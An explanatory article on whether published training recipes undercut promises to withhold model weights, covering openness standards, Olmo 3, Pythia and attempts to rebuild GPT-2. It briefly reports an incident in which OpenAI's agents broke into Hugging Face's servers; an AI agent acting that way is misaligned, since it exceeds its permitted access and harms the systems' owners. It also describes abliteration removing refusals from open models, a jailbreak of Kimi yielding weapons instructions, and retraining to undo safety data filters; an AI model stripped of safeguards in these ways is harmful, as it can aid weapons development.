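# Published training recipes and commitments to withhold model weights

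## What does a fully open release contain, and what does a promise to withhold weights cover?

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic with a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer starts with random weights and runs a training process that adjusts them little by little until the model is good at predicting a huge body of example text. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and adjust the weights further to change what it does.

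OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, while Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek lead among developers that offer weights for download, according to The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. A smaller group publishes the data, code and settings used to produce its models as well as the weights. It includes the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that develops Olmo, and EleutherAI, a grassroots research group that develops Pythia.

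Some developers have promised to keep the weights of their most powerful models private. Such a promise covers the weights, a file of numbers, but it does not settle whether that developer or another may publish instructions good enough for an outsider to produce a similar file. The dispute over open training recipes is about this question.

### The parts of a release

A model's recipe is everything a developer needs to train it apart from computing power. The largest part is the training data, which developers count in tokens (words or fragments of words). Ai2 released Olmicro, a family of five small models, on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the first and longest stage of training used between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on the model's size. The data part of a recipe also includes the developer's choice of sources, their proportions, and how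 they are filtered.

The code consists of the programs that clean the text, train the model and test the result. Settings are the values given to that code, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They fill a few lines and are easy to lose. In a forum discussion hosted by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the list of approved open-source licences, a veteran of the Debian operating system project imagined a developer who typed the settings at the command line and never wrote them down. He asked whether that model would be closed, or open and "just" badly documented.

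A recipe also specifies the order of the training stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses general text, and post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to reason. In practice there are more than two stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on AMD chips. It lists pretraining, mid-training on a different data mixture, an extension to long documents and three kinds of post-training. The developers released checkpoints from each stage.

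A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training. The original *OLMo* (2024) release included hundreds of them, and Olmicro has 1,707, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. Logs are the record the code keeps during training, and a second team can compare its own run against them.

Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved during training, and Ai2 notes that researchers can resume a training run from them. A developer that withheld a model's final weights but published a checkpoint from the last days of training would technically keep its promise, yet an outsider could finish the run with little compute. To be effective, a promise to withhold weights therefore has to cover such checkpoints too.

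The table gives a 2026 example of each kind of model. Its example of a withheld model is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November and offers only through an online service, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

| Kind of model | Example | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Use of the model through a paid service | The weights and most or all of the recipe |
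| Open-weight | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | The final weights | Most of the recipe, usually including the data |
| Fully open | Olmicro (Ai2) | Weights, checkpoints, data, code, settings and logs | Nothing that training requires, apart from the hardware |

The phrase "open source" doesn't reliably indicate what a release contains. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* uses it for models that come with weights, training code and data. ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* uses it for Olala mini 7A1B, whose release, according to ITPro, consists of weights, technical specifications and legal compliance documents. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* points out that most models labeled open source come with weights only, while their makers keep the datasets and training process private.

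### Two standards for openness

The Open Source Initiative tried to settle what "open source AI" means. Its board approved the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a process with over 100 participants from 27 countries, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*. To meet the definition, a developer must publish the model's parameters (the weights and other configuration values), the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and "data information". The last of these is enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

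The open source AI definition does not oblige a developer to hand over all the training data, as BigDATAwire (2024) reported when the definition came out. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, bases the duty on the data's legal status. The developer must share data that anyone may legally redistribute. For data that is public or that others can buy, the developer must say where to get it. For data that no one may pass on, such as medical records, the developer must describe it in enough detail for, say, a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

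The main reason for not requiring the full dataset is copyright. A contributor to the Initiative's forum explained that the European Union, Japan and Singapore allow developers to copy protected works for training, but that the European exceptions, the ones he knew best, give no right to republish them. A rule requiring the full dataset would therefore prevent open developers from using material that closed developers may lawfully use. Critics answered that anything less than full access compromises reproducibility and transparency.

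The dispute over raw training text matters less for rebuilding a model than it may seem. The data information clause is designed so that a competent outsider could use any release that satisfies it to build a comparable model (one of about the same ability, but with different weights), with or without the raw text. An exact copy is out of reach either way, since the Initiative concedes that even a system's creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably. But the clause sets no measure of "substantially equivalent", and it covers what a skilled person would need to know without specifying how many chips they would need.

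White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, took a different approach and graded releases by completeness. They divide a release into 17 components, a few of them optional, and sort these into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class before it:

- Class III (Open Model) requires the model's architecture, its final weights, a technical report, test results and short documents describing the model and its data.
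- Class II (Open Tooling) adds the code for training, running and testing the model, the test data and the supporting software.
- Class I (Open Science) adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper.

Class II thus adds the recipe's training code, and Class I adds its data. White and colleagues say that Class III is not enough for reproduction. They also require open licences throughout, so a developer who puts every file online under terms that restrict use earns no class. This requirement makes sense for judging whether a firm deserves the word "open", but it has little bearing on whether outsiders can rebuild a model, because a licence is unlikely to deter a person who intends serious harm.

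A release that includes the training recipe but withholds the weights would count as closed under both standards, even if it contained every instruction needed to train the model again. The Framework's lowest class requires the final weights, and so does the Initiative's definition.

### Why developers withhold weights

White and colleagues repeat a list of five properties that distinguish open models: broader access, easier customization, the ability to adapt and run them locally, the developer's inability to withdraw access, and its inability to monitor use. They treat all five as sources of both benefit and risk. Developers that withhold weights stress the risks, arguing that once weights are released they can't recall them, ensure that safeguards stay in place, or monitor use.

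A developer cannot recall weights after release, because copies sit on machines it does not control. If someone discovers a year later that the model is dangerously good at, for example, helping to make pathogens, the developer can publish a safer successor, but copies of the old model will remain in use. The operator of a hosted service can change or shut down its model for everyone at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that open weights carry somewhat more risk of misuse partly because developers cannot recall them, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'*.

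Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, and anyone who holds the weights can also undo that training. One technique, abliteration, stops a model from refusing anything. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". That count is a rough sign of how common the practice is, because it includes whatever matches the search. Peter Garraghan, who founded the security firm Mindgard, said in the same article that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

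The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it. Anthropic learned that customers had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development and banned the accounts, which it could do partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. CBS News compares this with a test in which Mindgard spent about a week getting Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to give bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Taken alone, the test is weak evidence against open weights, since Mindgard tampered with the model's instructions and did not need to alter its weights, and people trick closed models too. But with an open-weight model, someone can do this on a private machine without Moonshot knowing.

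Not everyone agrees that withholding weights is safer. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that open models strengthen defenders and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models to investigate a recent break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. Amodei replied that biology is different, because a capable model could help weaponize a virus quickly, while defences would take years even in the best case, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. The article also reports critics' charge that Anthropic is protecting its business from cheaper competitors.

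That charge is some reason for caution about who is making the argument, but the case for withholding weights is narrower than the critics imply, because it applies to models above some threshold of danger. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban.

All these worries are about what the holder of a dangerous model can do, regardless of who trained it. If an outsider trains a comparable model, the original developer cannot recall it, add safeguards to it or monitor its use. The promise to withhold weights then fails to serve its purpose, even though the developer has kept it.

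### Where recipes come in

It is easy to misread this as a complaint that Ai2 and EleutherAI let people rebuild Olmo and Pythia. Nobody needs a recipe for that. Both groups publish the finished weights, and a download is enough. Recipes bear on the promises in three other situations:

- Case (a): a developer withholds a model's weights but publishes its recipe.
- Case (b): an outsider takes one developer's open recipe, adds more compute (computing power) and tries to match a model that another developer withholds.
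- Case (c): an outsider retrains a released model with changes that its maker would not have made.

In case (a), the outsider has the instructions for the same model the developer is withholding, but has to supply the chips and skill. This is the clearest conflict between a promise and a publication, because the same developer made both.

Case (b) depends on whether a recipe still works at a much larger scale. There is a little evidence that results are predictable as models grow. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the test scores of the four smaller Olmicro models, and it predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. But the largest model has 2.7 billion weights and the next one down has 1.4 billion, so this tested less than one doubling, at sizes far below those of leading models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's larger fully open models, which have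 32 billion weights, and reports scores close to those of Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size from Alibaba. That is some way short of matching a withheld model. Older fully open models were further behind. The largest Pythia, from 2023, scores at about the level of chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam.

Case (c) concerns the developer's choices. Suppose a developer removes papers on dangerous viruses from its pretraining data before it trains and releases a model. Someone who has only the weights can add such papers afterwards through further training. Someone who has the recipe can restore them to the pretraining data and train a new model on them from the start. Openness standards make this easier, because the Open Source Initiative requires developers to publish their filtering methods and code, which show what kind of material was removed. Such retraining is a legitimate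 use of the release. The Initiative defends the right to retrain with altered data, and Ai2 invites researchers to branch from a checkpoint and try a different recipe. Scientists can use these steps to study what a filter does, and others can use them to undo it.

### The argument in premises

Put in order, the argument that open recipes undercut promises to withhold weights runs as follows.

1. A model is the product of a recipe, compute, and the know-how to carry out the recipe on the compute.
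2. Publishing a recipe removes the recipe as a barrier, for everyone and permanently.
3. After that, only the cost of compute and the scarcity of know-how protect a withheld model.
4. Some of the people whom the developer wanted to keep out can pay for the compute and find the know-how.

If all four conditions hold, withholding the weights only delays the spread of a capability, so a promise meant to prevent that spread has to cover training recipes too.

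Premise 1 is hard to dispute, though the boundary between recipe and know-how isn't fixed. Ettinger and colleagues had to recover from crashes during pretraining, and they ran each post-training stage several times with different settings before choosing a result. A second team with only a description of the method would have to relearn all that. Logs, checkpoints and final settings spare it part of the work, so a very complete release includes some know-how along with the recipe.

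The strength of premise 2 depends on the case. It holds almost by definition in case (a). In case (b), the published recipe is for a different and usually weaker model, and the developer may not have published whatever makes the withheld model better. In case (c), the weights were public from the start, so it is unclear how much retraining adds to what people can already do by modifying them.

Premise 3 may overstate the protection that remains. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It lets a rival extract abilities from a withheld model through its public service, without the developer's recipe. Amodei considers this a serious leak and wants action against industrial-scale distillation because he thinks it lets Chinese developers build stronger models with a limited supply of chips.

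The fourth premise is the most contested, and people with a stake in it disagree sharply. Octave Klaba, the chief executive of the French cloud company OVHcloud, says that know-how in model training "has become widely accessible" and that the cost of training has fallen twentyfold in three years. He said this while launching a product, a model with 7 billion weights that runs on an ordinary desktop processor, and his claim is weak evidence about models hundreds of times more expensive. Amodei's policy rests on nearly the opposite view, that China cannot out-build the United States at the frontier without American chips. If he is right, even a large state has trouble getting enough compute for frontier models, and a published recipe would not make up for the shortage.

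## How does a published recipe help someone build a comparable model?

Before the final training run, a developer has to collect and clean the training text, write software that keeps hundreds of chips busy, and run many smaller experiments to find data and settings that work. Someone with a complete recipe can skip most of that and go almost straight to the final run. How much a recipe helps therefore depends on how much effort it takes to find compared with running it. Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, is a good test case because its developers described how they found the recipe as well as the recipe itself.

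### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights (7B and 32B). Ettinger and colleagues published data, code, logs and checkpoints from every stage of training, and other researchers have used them. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists Olmo 3 checkpoints from step 0, before any training, to step 1,413,814, at the end of pretraining. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares checkpoints of the 7B model saved after each stage of post-training.

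Pretraining used a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of it web pages and most of the rest academic PDFs and code. The web pages came from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Ai2 filtered out spam, adult sites, text in other languages and documents that were too short or too garbled, which left 38.8 billion. It then removed exact copies, near copies and repeated passages, which left 9.7 billion. It also crawled 238 million academic PDFs and converted them to text. Ettinger and colleagues released the final mix (a reconstruction that covers every token the training runs sampled), a larger pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, and the programs that did the cleaning. An outsider can therefore download the mix instead of collecting and cleaning the data again.

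Ai2 ran a separate search to choose the proportions of the mix. It sorted its text by topic and source, then trained tiny models, with 30 million weights each, on different random mixtures, using about five models for every category of text. It fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mixture and solved for the best one, with no category allowed to repeat more than about four to seven times. The resulting mix leans heavily towards science, mathematics and software. Because tiny models take little computing power to train, the finished proportions save an outsider more staff time than computing power.

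The training code affects cost as well as convenience. Ai2's code processes 1,960 tokens per second on each chip when it trains the 32B model, about 41% of the chip's theoretical maximum. A team whose own code reached half that speed would pay twice as much for the same run.

Midtraining is a short extra training stage on 100 billion tokens of better text, including a large share of mathematics, code and question-and-answer material, much of it written by other AI models. It uses less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, but it raised the 7B model's average score on a group of maths tests from 23.5 to 59.8.

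Finding that mix took far more training than using it. To test a candidate dataset, Ettinger and colleagues combined 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a model on the mixture, and compared it with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they tried 25 sources in about 80 such tests and kept five of them. If every test had the standard length, the tests used about 800 billion tokens, eight times as many as the finished stage used. They also ran five rounds of full-length trials on candidate mixes. The published mix reflects the results of all these tests.

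Ai2 wanted to avoid the licence terms on some of the best existing data, so it made its own versions, which provide a small test of how well published instructions let others reproduce a dataset. SwallowMath is a set of mathematical web pages that its makers rewrote with Meta's Llama models. Ai2 used SwallowMath's prompt to have Alibaba's Qwen 3 rewrite similar pages. In short tests, the original raised scores on a maths benchmark by 16.0 points, and Ai2's copy, which was larger, raised them by 18.5. A copy of a coding dataset did worse, adding 5.0 points on a coding benchmark where the original had added 10.3. Ai2 needed two and a half times as much of the copied data to get a gain of 13.5.

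The next stage extends the model's maximum input length from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Developers do this in very different ways. Ettinger and colleagues list some who used fewer than 20 billion tokens and one who used 840 billion, and someone with only those reports would have to guess which approach to follow. Ai2 released its own mix, the 640-billion-token pool behind it and tests of the main choices. In one test, a mix with two thirds long documents lowered the model's scores on ordinary short tasks by 2.5 points, while a mix with one third lowered them by 0.8. The 32B model's maths average still fell from 69.7 to 61.4 during this stage. An outsider who has no use for long inputs can start from the checkpoint before it.

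Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, was trained on about 2.3 million examples. Open-weight models from other firms, chiefly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated much of the reasoning. For some coding problems, Ai2 generated up to 16 answers each and kept the ones that passed automatic tests. Producing these examples takes a good deal of computing, which outsiders can avoid repeating by using the dataset.

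In preference tuning, a model trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and learns to favour the better kind. Here the recipe includes an idea that an outsider might well have missed. Ettinger and colleagues found that training their model further to imitate Qwen 3 32B made it worse, but that Qwen 3 32B's answers became useful again when paired with poor answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. Preference tuning raised their own 32B model's score on a coding test from 75.8 to 81.9. The dataset has 200,000 prompts, but the idea is simple, and anyone who can download the two Qwen models could build something similar.

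The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces those that scored well. Ai2 released about 105,000 problems, the scoring programs and the training code. The code is probably the most useful of these, because generating the attempts takes most of the computing, occupying 20 of the 28 machines that trained the 32B model. Ai2's first version of the code took about 15 days to train the 7B model, and an improved version took 6 days to repeat the run, with similar results.

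Ai2 later continued its best 32B run for another 21 days, from 750 steps to 2,300, and called the result Olmo 3.1 Think. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Ettinger and colleagues stopped because they were short of compute, and note that performance had not levelled off. Someone with more chips could continue training from the published checkpoint.

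Ettinger and colleagues' results also give some idea of how much a good recipe matters compared with scale. Apertus 70B, a fully open Swiss model, is more than twice as large as Olmo 3 32B and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 6 trillion for Olmo. Yet its base version scored 39.7 on the maths tests, while Olmo's scored 61.9. Ai2's previous model of the same size, OLMo 2 32B, scored 4.6 out of 100 on the 2024 AIME, an American secondary-school mathematics competition. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6, after somewhat less base training.

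The AIME comparison makes the recipe look more effective than it is, though, because a large part of the improvement comes from training Olmo to imitate reasoning written by other models. An outsider can use the same open-weight models, but a team that wanted to surpass the best of them would need another source of good examples. Ai2's trouble with further imitation of Qwen suggests that imitation eventually stops producing gains.

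### Pythia and Olmicro

EleutherAI built Pythia so that researchers could study how models learn without training their own. According to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the suite has ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

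EleutherAI trained every model on the same text in the same order, and that order is also public. Anyone who repeats a run can therefore compare their model with EleutherAI's at 154 points in training, after both have processed exactly the same text. This is a stricter check than most releases allow. If the two models differ sharply, the fault lies in the new team's code or hardware.

Ai2 presents Olmicro as Pythia's approach applied to newer models, since Pythia's largest model can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Ai2 used one recipe for the pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension of all five Olmicro models. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, and pretraining the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines, which a well-equipped university could manage. The largest scored 56.5 on Ai2's tests, about the same as SmolLM3 3B's 56.7, after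 training on fewer than half as many tokens. Ai2 also released shorter experiments with other architectures, so outsiders can compare some alternatives with the design it chose.

### What the effort to match GPT-3 suggests about each ingredient

In 2022 Ben Cottier, an analyst writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to estimate the value of each part of a recipe. His main case was GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI described in 2020 but did not release. OpenAI published most of the model's settings, but not the code or the assembled dataset. EleutherAI, whose contributors were mostly part-time volunteers, worked for over a year on GPT-NeoX-20B, a smaller model in the same style, and released it in February 2022. Meta matched GPT-3's size with OPT-175B, in a project whose logbook covers about 11 weeks. Cottier estimated how much time or compute the public information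 had saved the two groups, and how much more they would have saved if the rest had been public.

| Ingredient | Who benefits | Estimated saving | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known settings | Anyone repeating GPT-3 | 8% of total compute | 1–20% |
| Known settings | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| Public training code | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Public training code | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
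| Public data and processing code | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

These estimates are one analyst's judgements about models that are now old, and their wide ranges are justified. To get the 8%, Cottier started with his own guess that the search for settings takes 35% of the compute for a model like GPT-3. A researcher at an industry laboratory had told him about 10%, and he gave that figure three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%. He then halved the result, reasoning that a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of a similar model. The figure for data has even less evidence behind it. EleutherAI needed several days just to remove duplicates from the Pile, and Cottier inferred that the whole job took at least ten times as long.

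Cottier concluded that published implementation details (the architecture, the settings and the account of the training process) did more overall to spread models like GPT-3 than published code, data or weights. Although the table shows that public code would have saved EleutherAI more time than known settings did, developers nearly always published the details, and published them early, while most kept code and data private or released them after others had produced their own. The ranking therefore reflects what developers published in those years. A developer that released everything on the first day, for a model near the front of the field, might have a larger effect than any release Cottier studied, and he thought the timing of code releases mattered a great deal.

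Cottier also judged that compute and talent limited people who wanted to train new models more than access to existing weights did. His two groups support the point about talent, since the same code would have saved EleutherAI's volunteers two months but Meta's engineers, who had less to learn, only two weeks. If that pattern holds, a published recipe helps inexperienced teams most. Those are also the teams that a promise to withhold weights is most likely to keep from having a comparable model, since a large company or a state can hire the expertise to build one.

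Olmo 3 allows a rough update of two of these figures. For supervised fine-tuning of the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues tested four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), or a little under 3% of what their 1,024-chip cluster could supply over the 56 days the model took. This figure excludes the searches in preference tuning and reinforcement learning and all the earlier work on smaller models, so the full saving from known settings must be larger and could plausibly fall within Cottier's range. As for code, the improved reinforcement learning software saves nine days on a single run of the 7B model.

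A published recipe now helps less with training code and more with post-training than it did in 2022. Good open training code has become common, so one more release adds less than GPT-3's code would have added in 2020. GPT-3 had nothing like Olmo 3's three stages of post-training, so Cottier's estimates don't cover the part of the recipe that now takes the most trial and error.

### Why the result is a comparable model

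Two runs of the same recipe end with different weights, because each training step changes the weights in a way that depends on their current values and on the batch of text at that step. A program generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed. A different seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the text, so the runs differ from the start.

Using the same seed does not fully solve this. Chips round the results of their arithmetic, and when hundreds of them add up partial results in a slightly different order, the rounding comes out differently. These differences can grow over a million steps. An outsider can get closer by starting from a public checkpoint, and Olmo 3 has one from step 0. Ai2 also made choices that no seed controls. Ettinger and colleagues selected among candidate models partly by asking them a set of questions and judging the answers by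 eye, which they call "vibe-tests", and their final supervised model is a weighted average of two candidates trained at different learning rates.

Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much results vary when the same recipe is repeated. They trained each of the five Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million weights nine more times, using the same code, data and settings but a new seed each time, which made ten runs at each size including the originals. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests barely depended on the seed. Only two of the 50 runs fell clearly outside the range of the others at their size, and in both the training error had jumped suddenly during the run.

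Two runs of one recipe get about the same number of questions right, but they often disagree on which ones. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Between runs with different random seeds, kappa settled at about 0.5, which counts as moderate agreement.

The stable average matters most for a promise to withhold weights, because the worry is about what a model can do. The moderate agreement leaves some doubt about narrow abilities, since a rebuilt model could match the original's overall score and still fail at a particular task the original does well. That doubt may shrink as models improve, because two models that are both nearly always right can't disagree very often. These results also come from very small models. Both unstable runs were at 410 million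 weights, the largest size in the study, where they made up two runs in ten. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether larger models are more prone to instability.

There is a little evidence from a larger model. Ai2 ran midtraining for the 32B model twice from the same pretrained checkpoint, with different seeds. The two versions averaged 66.8 and 65.4 on the maths tests and differed by less than a point on the other main groups of tests. Ettinger and colleagues then averaged the two sets of weights, and the resulting model scored 69.7 on maths. Because both runs shared all of pretraining, they are weaker evidence about a complete rebuild than the Pythia experiments are.

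### Moving a recipe to a larger scale

Someone who hopes to match a strong withheld model will usually have to run an open recipe at a larger size than its authors did. Developers also scale up their own recipes. Ettinger and colleagues worked out Olmo 3's recipe on models of 7B or smaller, then applied it "rapidly" to 32B. Cottier's industry source also described running many experiments on small models and looking for a pattern, because experiments at full size cost too much.

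Very small models score at chance on many tests, so a developer can't use those scores to tell good training data from bad. Ai2 instead measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer, which rises well before the model starts to choose that answer.

Ai2's data choices worked well when it moved from smaller models to larger ones. It set the proportions of its pretraining mix using models a thousand times smaller than the 32B model later trained on it. For reinforcement learning, it reused the mixture of problems designed for the 7B model at 32B because it lacked the time and compute to design another. In December 2025 it applied the recipe for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, a chat version that answers without long reasoning, at 32B. In Ettinger and colleagues' own tests, the result was the strongest fully open chat model of that size.

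Settings carried over less well. The 32B model needed twice the peak learning rate of the 7B model, with twice as much text in each step. Averaging two midtraining runs helped at 32B, while early experiments at 7B had shown no similar gain. Ai2 also had to search again for the post-training settings because, as Ettinger and colleagues explain, there is less theory to guide the choice and the best values depend on the base model. An outsider who scales up a recipe can therefore reuse the data with little extra work, but has to repeat part of the search for settings at the larger size, where training is more expensive.

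It is unclear whether open recipes keep working for much larger models. K2-V2, from the LLM360 project, is the largest fully open model with a strong reasoning recipe in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison. It has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. It beat Olmo 3.1 Think by 64.0 to 57.5 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and trailed it slightly on most of the maths and coding tests. That is mild evidence that open recipes still work at twice Olmo's size. Leading withheld models are probably many times larger than either. Each jump in size brings engineering problems that a smaller model's recipe doesn't address, because there are more chips to coordinate and more of them fail.

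### What the documents leave out

Published files leave out some of what a team needs to know, most obviously about hardware. A researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that every company has a somewhat different set-up and has to design its training around it. Code that Ai2 tuned for its own cluster of Nvidia H100 chips needs some adaptation to run on another cluster, and may need much more to run on another make of chip.

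Training runs also break down. A preference-tuning sweep for the 32B model should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, at least one of which was lost to similar trouble. Ettinger and colleagues report these delays, and their public logs will show many of the interruptions. The logs are much less help in deciding whether to restart from the last checkpoint, lower the learning rate or replace a faulty machine, which engineers mostly learn from experience.

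A thorough report passes on know-how by describing what went wrong. When Ai2 left special chat markers in its midtraining data, the model's score on a set of school arithmetic problems dropped from 49.43 to 0. The model had started to print the markers in its answers, which interfered with the scoring program. A newcomer without that warning might have spent days looking for a fault in the data. Ettinger and colleagues also name filters that made no difference and datasets that disappointed them, including four of the five parts of Nvidia's synthetic Nemotron collection. Cottier could not have counted this kind of help in 2022, when reports on large models rarely included so much of it.

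It is hard to estimate how much time and money a team would still need with a published recipe. Ai2's staff went from the start of training to a finished 32B reasoning model in 56 days, at an estimated cost of about $2.75 million, but this was their third generation of Olmo models. A capable team with the same files and chips but without that experience would take longer. EleutherAI's first attempt took over a year, though its volunteers had to write most of the code themselves.

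### Training without the developer's exclusions

An outsider may also want a model that the original developer chose not to make (case (c)). Every recipe contains decisions about what to leave out. Ai2, for example, removed adult sites, many documents with personal information, and post-training data with unclear licences. With open data and checkpoints, an outsider can return to the point of such a decision and continue with different data.

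How much work an outsider has to repeat depends on the stage at which the developer left material out. If the developer left it out of post-training, the outsider can start from the base model and repeat only the later stages, and in Olmo 3's case developing the base model had already taken over 90% of the compute. If the developer left it out of pretraining, the outsider has to repeat most of the work or settle for adding the material late. A published recipe also doesn't supply the missing material. Ai2 released its text after cleaning, so anyone who wanted what it had removed would have to collect that themselves.

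## Have withheld models been rebuilt from published recipes?

Outsiders have tried several times to rebuild models that their developers withheld. The two cases with good enough records to study are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's first LLaMA in 2023. Neither company published a full recipe. Each described its model in a paper but kept the dataset and training code private, so people trying to rebuild these models had much less to work with than Ai2 provides with Olmo 3.

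### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because, as it warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people could use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam.

OpenAI also withheld the dataset and the training code, so it kept back most of the recipe as well as the weights. Outsiders still learned the model's design, size and test results, and how OpenAI had chosen web pages for the dataset. It used pages linked from Reddit posts that had at least three points from other users.

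OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model from its published recipe. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what such models might lead to. Withholding the weights can therefore be judged by how much time it gained.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version with 124 million weights in February 2019, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model nine months after the announcement (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, and it shared the larger versions with four research groups under a legal agreement.

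### Connor Leahy's attempt

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own model of 1.5 billion weights in spring 2019. He had never used this kind of neural network or Google's AI chips before. According to his *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he spent about 200 hours on the project and €600 to €800 of his own money on building the dataset and testing the code. Google lent him the chips for the final run through a programme for researchers. The run lasted about a week on a cluster that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

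He had to guess several parts of the recipe. OpenAI's paper did not explain how it joined separate documents into one stream of text, and he was unsure about two settings, including how the learning rate changed during training. OpenAI's training algorithm needed more memory than his chips had, so he chose another. He also collected his own web pages and weighted the mix towards long ones.

Leahy thought he had succeeded, and announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Then OpenAI helped him measure the model properly, and it turned out to be far worse than GPT-2. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports each model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about each next word, so lower is better. His model scored 43.79 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2; 109.47 compared with 8.63 on LAMBADA, a test of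 predicting the last word of a passage; and 202.29 compared with 36.51 on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

He had missed this because his tests were faulty. Among other mistakes, he had let training text leak into the test text. He now doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He attributed the gap to differences in his training set-up and settings, and thought they would be easy to fix, but decided not to try.

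Leahy also decided not to publish the weights. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had not persuaded him, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Leahy came to think that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. This reason applied however good his model was. He also had a practical concern that someone could start from his weights and save a good part of the compute needed for a stronger model.

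By then he had already published his training code and instructions for building the dataset, so he had withheld the model's weights but released its recipe. This is a small example of case (a). The stakes were low because the recipe had produced a weak model, but the example shows how easily a careful person can treat the weights as the only sensitive part.

### OpenGPT-2

Two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models did better. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, report training and publicly releasing a model with 1.5 billion weights. They did so between six and nine months after the original announcement, when OpenAI had published the 774-million-weight version but not the full one. The students estimated the cost of training at about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google again supplied the compute.

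They built the dataset from Reddit links, as OpenAI had, and then removed near-copies, very short documents and Wikipedia pages, since several tests draw on Wikipedia. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, because OpenAI had said very little about its cleaning. They tried several times to get details of the model and its tests from OpenAI but failed. When OpenAI published a sample of its data, they found that its documents ran from 40 to 1,024 tokens, whereas they had removed anything under 128 tokens and set no upper limit.

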